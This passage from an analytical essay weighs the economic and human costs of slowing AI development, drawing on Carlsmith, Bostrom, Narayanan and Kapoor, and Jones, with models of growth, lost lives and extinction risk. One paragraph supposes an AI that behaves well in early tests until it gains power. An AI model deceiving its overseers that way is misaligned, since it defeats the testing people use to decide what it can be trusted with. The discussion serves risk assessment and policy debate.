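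Carlsmith prefers repeated checks to a single pause. Developers would have to show that each new step was safe before taking it, while harmless uses continued. He acknowledges that restraint would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence and leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. He also says it could concentrate power and let authoritarian countries catch up.

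### Which gains a delay postpones

Slow adoption keeps the economic cost of a delay in AI development small only if firms can continue the work of adopting AI during the delay. For example, an insurance broker can sort its client files and retrain its staff while AI companies pause. When the better model arrives a year late, the broker is better prepared to use it and has lost little.

With new medicines, the long wait for approval doesn't absorb a delay in AI progress, because a trial can't start until someone has found the drug. Suppose an advanced model would find a treatment in 2030 and testing would take eight years. If the model arrives a year late, patients get the treatment in 2039 instead of 2038. The argument that a slowdown would sacrifice little is therefore much stronger for office work than for gains that come through research.

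The timing of a slowdown also matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to move fastest once researchers have the dangerous system to study. They could run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He advises developing the system quickly, then pausing before putting it to wide use.

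If Bostrom is right, a pause would be more valuable later, though it would sacrifice the least output now. By the time such a system exists, more firms will probably be using AI well and will have more to lose from a pause. In the freeze example, a 1.2-point gap in potential reduces output by 0.3% when adoption is 25% and by 0.9% when it is 75%.

One reason Carlsmith gives for pausing earlier is that biological attacks may become more likely as AI spreads, which would make a later pause more dangerous. He also wants governments to prepare ways to slow AI development before they need them. This is the easiest part of his case to accept, because preparing costs little at any level of adoption.

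### Harms that don't wait for firms

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also believe that AI will spread slowly, but their essay *AI as Normal Technology* opposes limiting who can obtain powerful models. They think society should instead prepare to withstand harm, an approach they call resilience.

Slow adoption directly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case on accidents and loss of control. Firms rarely give a new system important decisions before it has proved itself on minor ones. A robot that ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether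 it is.

This reasoning has two weak points. First, an AI that behaved well until it had power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it, but nobody knows whether detection will keep pace. Second, AI companies adopt new models quickly. Their engineers use them every day to build the next ones, and self-improvement could happen inside a few such companies while slower industries, such as insurance, are still adopting AI.

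Deliberate misuse doesn't depend on how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI either, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Attackers don't need to get compliance approval or retrain staff. Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), who had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary measures. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and they became mainly defensive tools.

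Attackers took up AI agents quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using them since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, though more reporting or ordinary crime could explain some of the increase.

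The British findings also count against restricting models. Many attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so a slowdown that began in September would have left them with the same tools. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

But good security practice also depends on adoption capacity. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the worst defended, and such organisations tend to take years to change how they work. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. If attackers adopt a new model in weeks and hospitals need two years to fix their systems, a delay gives the hospitals time to catch up. This is the best argument for a slowdown based on slow adoption, and it has little to do with the slowdown's economic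 cost. It holds only if hospitals use the time and the delay also covers open-weight models.

### The cost in lives

Bostrom weighs the danger of superintelligence against the deaths it might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence (one that does what people intend) could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

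His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. With a more modest medical gain of 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33%.

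That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. It is shortest when the starting risk is low, when safety research is so fast that a short wait is enough, or when it is so slow that waiting achieves little.

The answer is sensitive to how many people die while everyone waits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now and a year of research would cut it to 18.5%. Bostrom's 40 years imply a yearly death rate of 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75%, which is about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. A person's chance of reaching the new era is then:

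| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly death rate of 2.5% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Yearly death rate of 0.75% | 80.0% | 80.9% |

Using Carlsmith's rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. He expects safety research to reduce the risk by that much each year for at least a few years.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and says that a full assessment would need to include other considerations. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would also prevent all their lives. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of some other catastrophe destroying civilisation's future at about 0.1%. On that view, waiting makes sense as long as each year of delay cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

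People also don't seem to value their own lives as the model assumes. It implies that older people should be the most eager to hurry, but in *Full speed ahead* the statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Slow adoption does little to reduce the number of lives lost to a slowdown, since a drug that reaches patients a year late misses a year of lives it could have saved, however long approval took. Specialised AI would do more if it reduced deaths from ageing before superintelligence arrived, because far fewer people would die during the wait. In one of Bostrom's examples, after a 90% drop in age-related decline, a 50-year delay loses no more lives than a delay of under ten years would today. Millidge's plan therefore depends heavily on whether narrow biology models can reduce deaths from ageing.

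### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simple model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they spend in a year. It is therefore worth running the AI for another year if

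yearly chance of extinction × 6 < yearly growth

If the risk is 1%, society should continue, because the 10% gain exceeds the 6% cost. At a 2% risk, the cost rises to 12%, more than the gain, so society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

The 6 rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them while life matters just as much. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At a 1% yearly risk, it is then best to run the AI for 40 years, with living standards rising 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a ceiling, however high incomes go. It is then best to stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

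Jones's richer model gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to get AI. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

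When wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite income justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite income, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them, since future people would live longer too.

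If slow adoption limits AI's effect on growth, the case for taking risks to raise income is weaker. In Jones's formula, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 1.5% when growth is 3% instead of 10%.

The model lets society choose only whether to use AI, not when. Jones notes that waiting may be best if the risk can fall. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after fixing a coding error in August 2025, reported that some pause is optimal under certain assumptions.

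Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts lost output and lost lives on the same scale. Based on how much Americans value safety, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or a little more than a year's GDP per head. In the worst version of the one-year freeze, the losses over ten years added up to 18% of a year's output. The freeze would be worth that loss if it cut everyone's chance of dying by just under 0.2 percentage points. Even if much faster adoption made the loss five times as large, a cut of less than one percentage point would be enough.

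Delaying medical advances could do more harm than the lost output. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, postponing it for a year would raise the average person's chance of dying by up to 0.75 percentage points, about four times the economic loss on the same scale. The actual increase would be smaller because no technology would save everyone at once. Still, the estimate suggests that the speed of adoption matters less to the decision than whether a delay makes AI safer and how much AI would improve health.

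### Rival countries and enforcement

A country that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival. Carlsmith thinks people often misread the incentives here. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. The country is then better off racing only if its rival races. If the rival waits, racing adds 40 points of risk, which outweighs almost any advantage from winning. Each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, but that trust is hard to build, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does.

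Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add a reason for holding back that doesn't depend on fear of losing control of AI. If other countries see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme action to stop it. The United States could make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI against them.

Economic rivalry between countries may be less urgent than it looks. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries get ahead by spreading a technology through their economies, the United States could pause developing more advanced models and stay ahead by using its existing ones more widely. But a government can use a new model for hacking or weapons research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave military AI out of their analysis.

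Enforcing a pause would rely mainly on controlling chips, which come from a few companies and fill large, visible data centres. Better algorithms are much harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, but AI could also speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could maintain a pause for a few years but probably not for decades.

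Kapoor and Narayanan are more pessimistic, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and rivals can match new abilities within months. Both views can be right, because copying what a frontier model already does takes much less computing power than going beyond it. A slowdown would therefore be easier to enforce than a lasting restriction on who may use existing abilities.

Millidge acknowledges that his narrow pause would be harder to police than a cap on computing power. Inspectors would have to check the data and exercises used in every large training run. A company could train its model on AI research, claiming that this also helps with biology, and end up with a model that can improve itself. But AI companies would have less reason to cheat, because his rule would leave them with a profitable business.

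If new models also needed international approval, American officials would assume that anything they showed the inspectors would reach China. A national regulator avoids this problem because it can see a company's secrets without competing with it. To be sure that nobody was doing secret research on algorithms, governments would also need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into military hands, and that a temporary pause could become permanent.

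### Making up the loss with better adoption

A government could try to make up for the output lost to a slowdown by helping lagging firms use existing models. In the freeze example, raising adoption from 25% to 30% in the first year would replace all the lost output. If models stayed a year behind and potential kept compounding, adoption in the tenth year would have to be 90% instead of 75% to do the same.

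Trials suggest that helping firms works, though not yet on that scale. The Indian mills kept more of their new practices when consultants gave practical help as well as advice. The INSEAD workshops were far cheaper, but established firms may respond less than start-ups did. Raising adoption by five percentage points across a whole economy would mean reaching many firms that never apply for such programmes.

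Narayanan and Kapoor suggest broader measures, including training, better access to government data and clearer rules. They say a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and that the 2016 rules on small drones led to a rapid rise in drone use. Both examples are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of what would have happened without the legal change.

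A government could run these programmes without slowing AI down, so their benefits don't count as benefits of the slowdown. Because capability and adoption multiply each other, higher adoption raises the cost of the slowdown. At 30% adoption, the freeze costs 0.36% of output in its first year instead of 0.3%. Support for lagging firms could still leave most firms better off than they are today, which may make a slowdown politically possible.

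A slowdown would offset some of its own economic cost by giving firms less reason to wait. Firms that expect a much better model soon have a reason to put off reorganising, as Nathan Rosenberg argued about earlier technologies. If they believed the next big improvement was several years away, some would start now. Nobody has measured how many AI projects are delayed for this reason, but if starting them raised adoption by five percentage points, the first year of a freeze would cause no net economic loss.
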